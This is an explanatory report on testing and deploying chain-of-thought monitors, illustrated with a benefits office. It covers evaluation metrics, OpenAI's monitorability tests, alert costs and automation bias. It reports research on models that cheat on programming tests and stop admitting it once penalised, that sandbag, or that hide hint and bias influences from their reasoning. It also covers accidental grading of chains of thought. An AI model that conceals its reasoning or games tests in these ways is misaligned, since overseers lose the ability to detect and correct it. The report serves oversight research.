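
With 50,000 claims a month, the benefits office would probably need an AI monitor to read the reasoning records and flag suspicious ones for staff. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use such monitors, according to METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Before relying on a monitor, the office needs to test it on cases already known to be sound or problematic, to measure how many problems it catches and how often it flags a sound case.

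### Two rates and a combined score

Suppose the office collects 200 reasoning records, 100 from cases with a planted problem and 100 from sound cases. The monitor flags 80 of the problem cases and leaves 90 of the sound ones unflagged. Its true-positive rate, the share of problem cases it flags, is 80%, and its true-negative rate, the share of sound cases it leaves unflagged, is 90%.

Either rate can mislead when it stands alone, since a monitor that flags every case has a true-positive rate of 100%. Many researchers therefore multiply the two:

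g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

This measure is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates, hence its name. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, the plain average of the two rates. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), for example, uses it as its main measure of how well monitors find errors in reasoning.

| Monitor | True-positive rate | True-negative rate | g-mean² | Balanced accuracy |
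|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's monitor | 80% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| A more suspicious monitor | 90% | 80% | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Flags half the cases at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A random monitor scores 0.25 on g-mean², so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing. The more suspicious monitor gets the same score as the office's, but it misses half as many problems and raises twice as many false alarms. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) reports a similar problem in tests that nudged models either explicitly or by implication. In one setting, the monitor's true-positive rate was 11 percentage points higher for explicit nudges, but g-mean² was only 0.01 higher because the monitor also flagged more of the cases in which the nudge had changed nothing. The office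 should record both the true-positive and false-positive rates, whatever single score it reports.

With only 100 cases of each kind, the 0.72 has a margin of error of about 0.08, so a score of 0.76 isn't enough reason for the office to choose another monitor. The office also can't tell from the rates alone how many alerts staff would get in a month, because that depends on how common problems are in live claims.

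### OpenAI's three kinds of test

The most extensive tests of this sort come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Melody Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI announced the paper in December 2025 in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, or task settings. The evaluations fall into three groups according to how the tester knows the truth.

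In an intervention test, the tester changes one thing in the prompt, and the monitor has to work out from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. For example, the tester adds a hint to an exam question and asks the monitor whether the hint influenced the answer. This is similar to a cue test, but the tester scores the monitor's judgement, not just whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

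Process tests use tasks with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of a handful of theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.

An outcome-property test uses a property of the output that the tester can check without reading the reasoning. For example, OpenAI gives models programming tasks that should be impossible to pass honestly, so a passing result means the model cheated. The monitor then has to find the cheating.

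OpenAI ran these tests on its own reasoning models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. It compared them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek R1 model, all of which give access to their full chains of thought. It found most of the leading models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". The clearest exception was the very low scores on a test of whether a monitor could detect reasoning about pleasing the user. That fits Young's hint experiment, in which models often failed to acknowledge an expert's opinion as a reason for their answer.

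In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final output. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar gap in a test of bias. When the monitor read only the answer written for the user, g-mean² was much lower for every model, because the models rarely disclosed the bias there. OpenAI's results are for raw chains of thought, so they may not hold for summaries.

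Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match the capability of a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing cost a "monitorability tax". It may be worth paying for routine claims, where the office could use a smaller model and let it reason for longer. But OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once, and measured capability on mathematics, science and programming, so the office would have to check that the result holds for its own claims.

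Larger and more capable monitors generally detected more problems, and reasoning models did better as monitors when allowed to reason for longer. The extra reasoning improved results more when the monitor could read the monitored model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers.

OpenAI also tried asking the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint. Monitors then detected more problems, especially if the model had reasoned only briefly at first. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought rather than the model's direct reply. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary. An office running an open-weight model could ask such questions about a disputed claim if it has kept the full conversation. With a hosted model, it might receive only the reply.

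### Correcting for chance

Unlike the simple example of 200 records, an intervention test may not show which individual decisions a remark changed. Suppose the office adds a caseworker's remark that a claimant "seems evasive" to a file, then runs the claim 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. The model refuses the claim 60 times with the remark and 30 times without it. The remark accounts for about 30 of the 60 refusals, but nobody can tell which ones, because any single refusal might have happened anyway.

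OpenAI's method therefore asks only whether the monitor flags enough of them:

share due to the cue = (rate with the cue − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cue

true-positive rate = share of cued answers flagged ÷ share due to the cue, up to a maximum of 100%

Here, half of the 60 refusals are due to the remark, so a monitor that flags 30 or more of the 60 gets a true-positive rate of 100%. One that flags 24 gets 80% (24/30).

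This may overstate the monitor's detection rate. All 24 flags might have been on refusals that would have happened without the remark, in which case the monitor detected nothing. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the credited rate is an upper bound on the true rate, and that even unlimited runs may not close the gap between them. The gap disappears if the model never gives the cued answer without the cue, so the office can test with claims that the model always accepts when the remark is absent. Every refusal is then due to the remark, and the monitor should flag all of them.

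The true-negative rate also needs care. Lewis-Lim and colleagues follow OpenAI in calculating it separately for runs without the cue and for runs where the cue was present but the model didn't give the cued answer. They multiply the geometric mean of these two rates by the true-positive rate, so a monitor can't score well just by not flagging runs without the cue. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the true-negative rate because a cue may have influenced the model even where it didn't produce the expected answer. In the office's test, a monitor that flags an accepted claim because the model wrote a page of concerns about the remark has not clearly made a mistake.

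Random variation caused another problem. OpenAI runs each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without, and the original scoring kept every question for which the targeted answer was more common with the cue. Even if a cue has no effect, chance will produce such a difference for about half the questions, and the monitor then loses marks for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, when they released many of the tests and the scoring code in April 2026.

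Keeping only the questions with large differences can solve this only if separate runs are used for the selection and the score. Otherwise, the selected questions will tend to be those where chance exaggerated the effect. The new code uses 60% of the runs, or 18 of each 30, to decide whether the effect exceeds its margin of error (1.96 standard errors), and calculates the score from the other 12. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, OpenAI doesn't report a result for that test.

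The correction changed one of OpenAI's findings. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that the models had mostly stopped sandbagging and were simply getting some questions wrong. The new rule excludes these later results from reporting.

This strictness means that few questions qualify. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open...* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from the hint test on three DeepSeek models of different sizes. On average, 16% to 17% of 445 science questions qualified, and 3% to 5% of 500 mathematics questions did. The qualifying questions also differ from model to model, so two models' scores may come from different questions. An office comparing two suppliers' models should look at the claims that qualified for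 both.

The post also reports errors in the labels of the supposedly impossible programming tasks. One task demanded a program of at most 96 characters, which was assumed to be impossible. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote a valid program of 93 characters, and the test counted it as cheating. When the authors sorted such cases by hand and used the strictest definition of cheating, the monitor's score on the two program-length tests rose by about 17 percentage points. Wrong labels make a monitor's score unreliable, and an office would have the same problem if its "sound" cases included decisions that an official got wrong.

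The authors think outcome-property tests deserve the most attention, because only they measure whether a monitor can detect harmful actions. That may be right for a company worried about sabotage. In a benefits office, letting a claimant's surname influence a decision is itself harmful, so intervention tests are just as important.

### Three tests for the benefits office

To run an intervention test with the caseworker's remark, the office could choose perhaps 200 varied claims that the model reliably accepts, add the remark to each, and collect the refusals. It would mix the reasoning records from these refusals with records from ordinary refusals of files without the remark, then ask the monitor which decisions rested on something other than the evidence and the rules. The same procedure works for surnames and postcodes, with a separate score for each.

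For a process test, the office needs claims where different methods lead to different figures. A self-employed claimant's income might come to €1,150 a month averaged over a year and €1,400 averaged over the last three months. The amount in the draft shows which period the model used. The office would remove the final figure from the reasoning record and ask the monitor to name the method. Some drafts will use each method, so the office can measure both a true-positive and a true-negative rate. The LessWrong post argues that OpenAI's process tests can only measure the true-positive rate, since a wrong answer doesn't show which route the model tried.

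An outcome-property test is the easiest of the three to set up. The office already has old claims that officials decided and nobody successfully appealed. It can run the model on them, have two experienced officials check the drafts, and collect 100 drafts with an error, such as treating a four-weekly payslip as monthly, and 100 correct ones. The monitor reads the records without seeing the officials' findings.

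Each test should include a run in which the monitor sees the file and the draft but no reasoning record. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker et al., 2026) uses a similar comparison to define the uplift from monitoring as the gain in accuracy from reading the chain of thought as well as the prompt. If the monitor catches 76 of 100 payslip errors without the records and 80 with them, the records add very little. The office might then avoid a difficult negotiation with the supplier over access to the raw text.

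The office also needs to score the monitor on cases it did not use to write the monitor's instructions. METR's monitor for detecting clues had a true-negative rate of 99.95% on the examples used to develop it and 96.2% on new ones. False alarms therefore rose from about one in 2,000 sound cases to one in 26, possibly in part because METR deliberately made the new examples diverse.

Even new examples can be too easy to detect. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) collects examples of misbehaviour by AI agents, and those that researchers prompted are often obvious. METR cautions that a strong score on the dataset is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. A benefits office can reduce this problem by using errors the model actually made in drafts, and by wording any planted remark the way its caseworkers write.

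### Why faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

A monitoring score doesn't establish whether the reasoning is faithful. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes out a long multiplication but skips the step where 2 times 2 is 4. The text is an incomplete account of the computation, but any monitor that can fill in the missing step can still follow it. A monitor can also fail because it can't interpret relevant information that is in the text. OpenAI therefore concentrates on monitorability and considers faithfulness only as far as it affects monitoring.

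Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested both directions on open-weight models. In one study, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looked for security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models then rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury was given the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer. Its rating matched the human rating only 42% of the time, while rating every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across this model and two others, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case it approved a coherent explanation of how hidden characters in a text would overflow the computer's memory, although the program would have stopped reading at those characters.

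A jury with the code and the reference answer doesn't need a faithful chain of thought to judge whether an analysis is right, so the jury's failure is little evidence about faithfulness. Li and colleagues also looked for signs that the written reasoning was connected to what happened inside the model. When they suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This weakly suggests a connection, and they don't claim that it proves the reasoning faithful.

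The jury's score is probably not typical either, because Li and colleagues deliberately included a high share of cases that monitors get wrong. A jury drawn from three different companies did better at the simpler task of separating correct analyses from the rest, reaching 71% accuracy against a baseline of 53%. The study does establish that a capable monitor can have all the information it needs and still approve a plausible mistake. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible.

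The other study gave the DeepSeek model exam questions with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. A GPT-5.4 monitor then had to separate 11 cases where the note had changed the answer from 11 where it had not, and got all 22 right. But the model had given the professor's answer in every changed case and the correct answer in every other case. A simple rule based only on the answer would also have scored 22 out of 22, so the result is no evidence that the reasoning helped the monitor, and it leaves open whether the reasoning was faithful. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model that produced the note's effect on its answers all failed.

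Li and colleagues propose that anyone making a claim about reasoning should state which property they mean, what text they examined, and which links in the chain from model to monitor they tested. They mark each link as supported, unsupported or merely assumed. For the benefits office, such a statement might look like this:

| What the office wants to do | Link it depends on | Status |
|---|---|---|
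| Send drafts to an official when the monitor finds a payslip error | From the stored record to the monitor | Supported, if the monitor beat the run without records on new cases |
| Treat the draft as based on the written calculation | From the reasoning to the answer | Assumed, until someone edits the calculation and sees whether the draft changes |
| Tell a claimant that the record shows how the model decided | From the model's computation to the text | Unsupported, if cue tests found omitted factors |

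The office could reasonably go ahead with the monitor even if it never resolved the other two rows. But it would be wrong to cite the monitor's 80% detection rate in a letter telling a claimant that the record explains why her claim was refused.

### Tasks that require written reasoning

A monitor should be more likely to detect problems when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues argued this from how transformers work, and *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) supports it with experiments. On sufficiently difficult tasks, models had to do part of the computation in the chain of thought, and what they wrote was enough for monitors to detect what they were doing. According to Bürger and colleagues, detection in these experiments was perfect or nearly perfect. Emmons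 and colleagues attribute many earlier failures to easier tasks, where a model can settle on an answer internally and then write a justification for it.

METR's experiment with harder clues had a similar result. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated the comparison with 11 models from six families. The rate at which models followed hints without disclosing them was well above the baseline for simple hints, but close to it for hints that took some computation. Dhoot also found that whether a model needs written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task, so a test result for one model is not a safe basis for relying on another.

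Emmons and colleagues limit their claim to monitoring a running system to prevent severe harm. They treat auditing for bias as a separate problem, in which after-the-fact justifications are a real concern. Their results therefore offer little reassurance to an office checking whether a surname influenced a decision.

Bürger and colleagues have since shown that monitoring can fail even when the task requires written reasoning. They gave small open-weight models difficult classification problems, including diagnosing thyroid disease from 22 details about a patient. To test whether a detail mattered, they removed the sentence containing it and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. They counted the chain of thought as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving that diagnosis without one.

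For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that met this condition, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never gave either as a reason. A language model judged whether they did, counting a detail only if the reasoning actively used it. Its judgements matched the researchers' labels at least 93% of the time on the three diagnosis and classification tasks.

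The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry must have influenced the model mostly while it was reasoning, without that influence appearing in what it wrote. Bürger and colleagues checked whether the model had instead worked through the difficult part in writing and let these details affect the answer only at the end. They added each detail only after the reasoning had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and about 14% for the thyroxine entry.

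These results come from models with at most 31 billion parameters and concern harmless behaviour. They also rest on the assumption that a detail with a measurable effect is important enough to appear in the reasoning. Still, they show that a difficult task does not guarantee informative reasoning. Bürger and colleagues distinguish between needing written reasoning to reach the answer and needing it to process the factor the monitor is meant to detect. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the factor itself takes many consecutive steps to process, as was very likely the case in the experiments by Emmons and colleagues.

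In a long record of the model's reasoning about a complicated self-employment claim, the monitor could therefore find every arithmetic error but no sign of the bias that decided how the model treated a doubtful receipt.

The office can test part of this itself if its model lets users switch reasoning off. It could run 100 income calculations with known answers, both with and without reasoning. If the model gets 95 right without reasoning, it doesn't need to write out the calculation, and a future version might stop doing so. If it gets only 10 right without reasoning but 95 with it, it relies on the written steps, and a monitor has a good chance of finding the error in the five it still gets wrong.

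## Running a monitor on live casework

Half of the records in the office's test set contained a planted problem, but problems will be much rarer in live claims. If 1% of the 50,000 monthly claims have a problem, the monitor must find 500 claims among 49,500 sound ones, and most of its alerts may be false even if it did well in testing.

NIST's findings suggest that the office has no validated procedure to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) bases those findings on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Practitioners reported that they lacked trusted standards, performance baselines and thresholds for deciding when to act. One said it was unclear what to do after someone detected an anomaly. The report collects views and doesn't test any method. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before OpenAI and others published most of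 their monitorability tests. However, those tests use prepared cases and provide little evidence about live use.

### A working order

A reasonable routine for the benefits office has five steps:

1. Define what the monitor should flag, with an example of each problem and the evidence that would confirm it. "Income error" is too vague. "The monthly income in the reasoning doesn't match the payslip" is something an official can check.
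2. Screen every claim before an official signs the draft.
3. Send each flagged claim to an official who has the authority to change the decision, along with the passage that caused the alert.
4. Draw a random sample of the unflagged claims and have officials check those too.
5. Record whether the official confirmed the problem, what evidence settled it, what changed in the decision and how long the check took.

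The timing in step 2 is easy to get wrong. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses public documents to examine how AI companies oversee their own coding agents. The monitors it describes run after an agent has finished its session, so a warning can arrive after a reviewer has approved the code. A benefits claim can usually wait an hour for the monitor's result before anyone approves it.

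The outcomes from step 5 show which problems keep coming back. If officials confirm 60 payslip errors in a month, the office should correct the model's instructions instead of catching the same error every month. The records can also prevent misguided cuts to monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues warn that organisations under pressure may remove monitoring rules that have never found a real problem. Such a rule may be useless, or it may be missing real problems, and only checks on unflagged claims can show which.

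### What the alerts would cost

Suppose the monitor performs on live claims as it did in the earlier example, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a true-negative rate of 0.90. It catches 400 of the 500 problem claims and misses 100. It also flags 10% of the 49,500 sound claims, which is 4,950 false alarms. The table compares this with a stricter setting that flags a claim only when the signs of a problem are stronger. Each alert takes ten minutes to review.

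| | Rates of 0.80 and 0.90 | Rates of 0.60 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught | 400 | 300 |
| Problems missed | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 495 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7.5% | 38% |
| Review time a month | 890 hours | 130 hours |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.59 |

The stricter setting has the lower g-mean², but it may suit the office better because it needs about one full-time reviewer, compared with six for the other setting. The score doesn't reflect this because it weights the two rates equally, although there are 99 sound claims for every problem claim. It also stays the same however common problems are, even though more of the alerts are real when problems are more common. If 10% of drafts were wrong, as Nevada's accuracy target would allow, 47% of the alerts at the first setting would be real.

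False alarms also affect how officials treat correct alerts. At the first setting, an official who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 92.5% of the time. Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. Suppose tired officials recognise only 60% of the real problems among the 5,350 alerts at the first setting, but would recognise 80% among the 795 at the second. Both settings then lead to 240 corrected claims, but reviewing the alerts takes almost seven times as long at the first.

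If the officials stay alert, the first setting catches 100 more problems but takes about 760 more hours, or 7.6 hours for each extra problem. That is too long to spend on a misspelt address, but probably not on a mistake that would cause a family to lose its rent money. The office could use this more sensitive setting only where mistakes do the most harm. If 15,000 of the claims are refusals, and problems are as common among them as among other claims, using the first setting for refusals and the stricter one for everything else would catch 330 problems in about 360 hours. The office would miss 30 problem refusals instead of 60. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend tiering by risk in this way, though for whole AI deployments.

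The office could also have a more capable monitor re-read whatever the first one flags. If the second monitor correctly classifies 90% of both the real problems and the false alarms, officials receive 360 real alerts and 495 false ones, which is better than using the stricter setting alone. AI companies monitor their own agents in similar layers, with automated checks on most activity and human review of a small share. Layering can also reduce computation. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one safety filter from 23% to about 1% by reserving the more intensive analysis for traffic that a light check had flagged.

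The weakness in the two-monitor calculation is that it assumes the monitors make mistakes independently. If one language model accepts a well-argued error, another may too, as the jury of three OpenAI models did in the study by Li and colleagues. Using a model from a different company may help, but the office would have to test the pair together.

All these figures also depend on rates that a small test can't estimate precisely. In a test with 100 sound cases, a true-negative rate of 0.90 has a margin of error of about 0.06, so the office might get from 2,000 to 8,000 false alarms a month. It should run the monitor on a week of old claims before deciding how many reviewers it needs. This will immediately show how many alerts the monitor raises, but not how many problems it misses.

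### Checking what the monitor missed

Officials see the monitor's false alarms every day but have to look for its misses. Appeals reveal some misses, but only months later and only for claimants who appeal. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes correct answers for live cases as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Checking a random sample of cases lets the office get some of those answers while it can still correct the decisions.

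At the first setting, the monitor leaves 44,650 claims unflagged, and 100 of them, or about one in 450, have a problem. If officials check 500 of these claims each month, they will find one problem on average, and in about one month out of three they will find none. A month with no finds is weak evidence because it is still compatible with a problem rate of up to about 0.6%, or 270 missed claims.

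The office should therefore add the months together. Suppose officials find 7 problems in 3,000 sampled claims over six months:

estimated misses a month = 7 ÷ 3,000 × 44,650 ≈ 104

The margin of error is about 40 to 215. If officials also confirm 400 real alerts a month, the monitor's true-positive rate on live claims is about 79%, and probably between 65% and 90%. Checking the sample takes about 83 hours a month at ten minutes a claim, though it may take longer to check a file properly without an alert as a guide.

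The office can learn more from the same number of checks if the monitor gives each claim a suspicion score. It could use 300 of its 500 checks on the 5,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores and 200 on the rest. It must then estimate the total for each group separately, so four problems among the 300 would imply about 67 in that group of 5,000. Applying the combined rate from all 500 checks to every unflagged claim would exaggerate the total. Every unflagged claim needs some chance of selection, because the office is looking for problems that the monitor doesn't recognise.

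The officials who do these checks shouldn't know which claims the monitor flagged. The office can hide this by mixing the sample with the alerts. If it also adds some claims with known errors, it can measure what share of errors the officials find. If they find only 70% of the known errors, they probably found a similar share of the others, so the estimate of 104 should rise to about 150.

The office also has to rerun some of the sampled claims with the surname changed, because reading a sample won't reveal whether a surname affected a decision. Without those reruns, a report that officials checked 3,000 unflagged claims and found no discrimination would be very weak evidence that there was none.

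### Whether officials catch the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces and discount evidence against it. The OECD lists it among the emerging risks for civil servants who use AI. It also mentions selective adherence, in which people follow a system's advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. For example, an official who expects certain claimants to cheat might check drafts in their favour closely but approve refusals with little scrutiny.

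The strength of automation bias depends on the person and the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and none in four others. Those four all had experts doing tasks that matched their work, and the evidence was much weaker in the other studies with this design. Many of the studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the outcome. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), researchers gave people wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. After adjusting for differences such as age and experience with AI, they estimated that 8.3% of cadets at the US military academy West Point would follow the advice, compared with 18.2% of the general public. Trained benefits officials may also do better than the volunteers in most experiments, though a heavy caseload would reduce that advantage.

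If an official can sign a draft with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the office can expect fewer rejections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. The office could require a short written reason for both approvals and rejections.

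An office employs reviewers to catch an AI system's errors, but showing them the system's answers can help mainly on the cases it gets right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Participants who saw the model's two best candidate answers did much better on the questions it got right, but not meaningfully better on the 76 it got wrong.

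### What the model's reasoning adds

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing the reasoning makes a difference. They recruited high school graduates, in five groups of 25, and gave each person eight hard science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Most participants couldn't solve the problems themselves, so they had to judge the answers largely from what they were shown. They earned a bonus for correct judgements. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the paper's reported accuracy figures.

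| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The raw chain of thought | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of it | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who read the raw chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw no reasoning, and about as many wrong ones. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But the raw text didn't help participants reject wrong answers, which the office needs a reviewer to do. Only the arguments for and against reduced the acceptance of wrong answers, and with about 100 wrong answers in each group, a drop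 of 6 points could easily be chance. The office could try such arguments with little effort by having the monitor write the best case against each flagged draft.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. In its study of 20 volunteers, a model's explanations raised people's accuracy on questions about trustworthiness by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But people who simply follow a model that is usually right will also become more accurate, so an average gain doesn't show that they would notice the model's mistakes.

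How well people notice a mistake depends heavily on its kind. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a single chain of thought judging whether behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some of the chains contained a planted error. Participants noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions, where the chain skipped an important premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. As monitors for omissions, they would therefore score a g-mean² of about 0.33, not much better than random flagging.

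AI models given the same task had the same weakness, so officials may not catch what a monitor misses. Both are likely to overlook a medical letter that the reasoning never mentions. A checklist of the documents on file would be a better safeguard, because neither would then have to notice that something is missing. Park and colleagues also found that confident wording made people less likely to spot errors, without changing how far they agreed with the verdict. They had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether the reasoning helped overall.

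Officials' preferences are a poor guide to how the office should display a model's reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats by asking 50 participants to find inserted errors. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step text. The formats they preferred also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning. Staff might therefore like a supplier's structured summary but be worse at checking the reasoning with it.

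None of these experiments tested officials deciding real claims with the file in front of them. Having the file probably gives officials an advantage when a document such as a payslip can settle the matter. Otherwise, they are in much the same position as Palod and colleagues' participants.

### Reading the file first

What the official reads first may strongly affect the review. Carlucci and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the University of Oxford and the risk-management organisation SaferAI, describe a pattern they call rationale-anchored review. An AI agent submits code with an explanation of what it does and why. The human reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and ends up confirming that the code matches the stated intent instead of judging the code independently. They think more time would not solve this, because "a careful reviewer is still anchored".

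Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* presents this as something reviewers tend to do, but in the paper, Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't confirmed that it occurs in practice. They derived the pattern from how the steps of the process depend on one another. The hypothesis is plausible and fits casework well. An official who receives a draft refusal with two pages of orderly reasoning learns from it what to look for in the file, and she may never ask what else the file contains.

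An office can reverse the order by having the official read the application and evidence and note a provisional decision in a line or two before opening the draft and its reasoning record. At five extra minutes a claim, this would take more than 4,000 hours a month for the whole caseload, but only about 66 hours for the 795 alerts at the stricter setting. The official should also wait to open the alert until she has made her note, since it suggests an answer too.

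The office could test the benefit by planting known errors in 200 old claims, assigning the claims at random to officials who read either the file first or the reasoning first, and comparing the results. If the first group caught 70 of its 100 errors and the second caught 55 of its 100, the difference would be slightly larger than chance would normally produce. Adding a third group that never saw the reasoning would show whether officials should read it at all or leave it to the monitor.

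## How training and model design make reasoning harder to read

A monitor can only find what the model writes down, and the supplier's choices largely determine what that is before the benefits office signs a contract. These choices can make the written reasoning less complete even if no one wants to hide anything. Developers have sometimes let graders read the reasoning during training, which can teach a model to leave things out. Newer models can also do more work without writing it down, and some architectures increase this ability. Training for shorter reasoning may remove steps that an auditor needs.

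### Rewarding or penalising the reasoning

Suppose a model in reinforcement learning gets one point for passing a programming test, but loses it if a grader finds an admission of cheating in the chain of thought. Cheating openly earns nothing. Solving the task honestly earns a point, but may be too hard for the model. Cheating without mentioning it also earns a point, and the model only has to change its wording. Training will therefore tend to remove the admission, whether or not it removes the cheating.

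In an experiment OpenAI researchers published in March 2025, a reasoning model being trained on programming tasks learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. The researchers had a second model read its chain of thought, and they lowered the reward when the text showed an intention to cheat. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote that it meant to. The Frontier Model Forum's advice against training chains of thought to "look nice" addresses this danger.

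The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* warns that training a chain of thought to be shorter, more readable or more consistent in style could also break its connection to the reasoning that produced the answer. This could happen even if the grader ignores bad intentions. The warning is not an experimental result, but these are the improvements a customer would be most likely to request.

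### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has committed not to put direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models, but in 2026 it disclosed that it had accidentally applied such pressure. During reinforcement learning, language models that could see the chain of thought had graded some of the models' attempts. OpenAI discovered this when it built software to detect such errors and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research's assessment of OpenAI's account.

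Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. It affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains near the end of its training, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. A miscommunication also affected Opus 4. Comparing the 8% with OpenAI's 1.5% doesn't show which company did more damage, because the damage depends on how much the chains of thought influenced the scores.

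OpenAI concluded that its own error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, and gave three kinds of evidence:

- Graders that could see the chain of thought gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't.
- The models' monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unchanged, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.
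- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately trained on properties of the chain of thought, such as how confident it sounded. The amounts of training it tried were not enough to change them, and all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, and estimates that this evidence reduces its extra concern about the affected models by about 80%. The remaining doubt is about rare remarks. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader penalized it only in those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, and neither the comparison of graders nor the monitorability score would detect the change. Redwood Research estimates that there is about a 3% chance that the training suppressed remarks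 of this kind.

Those attempts would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of the total, or 15 in a million. Redwood Research gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error. It then argues that the leading companies do so much training that even the larger fraction may exceed the training in almost all published research on the subject. The correct figure weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI treats the scale of its training as a commercial secret. Redwood Research also acknowledges that OpenAI's evidence would not convince someone who suspected the company of publishing only what helped its case.

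If a model used to remark on a claimant's surname in a few records out of every thousand, those remarks could disappear without changing a general monitorability score. For an office worried about surnames, a supplier's assurance that the average score has not changed is therefore weak evidence about a rare but serious problem.

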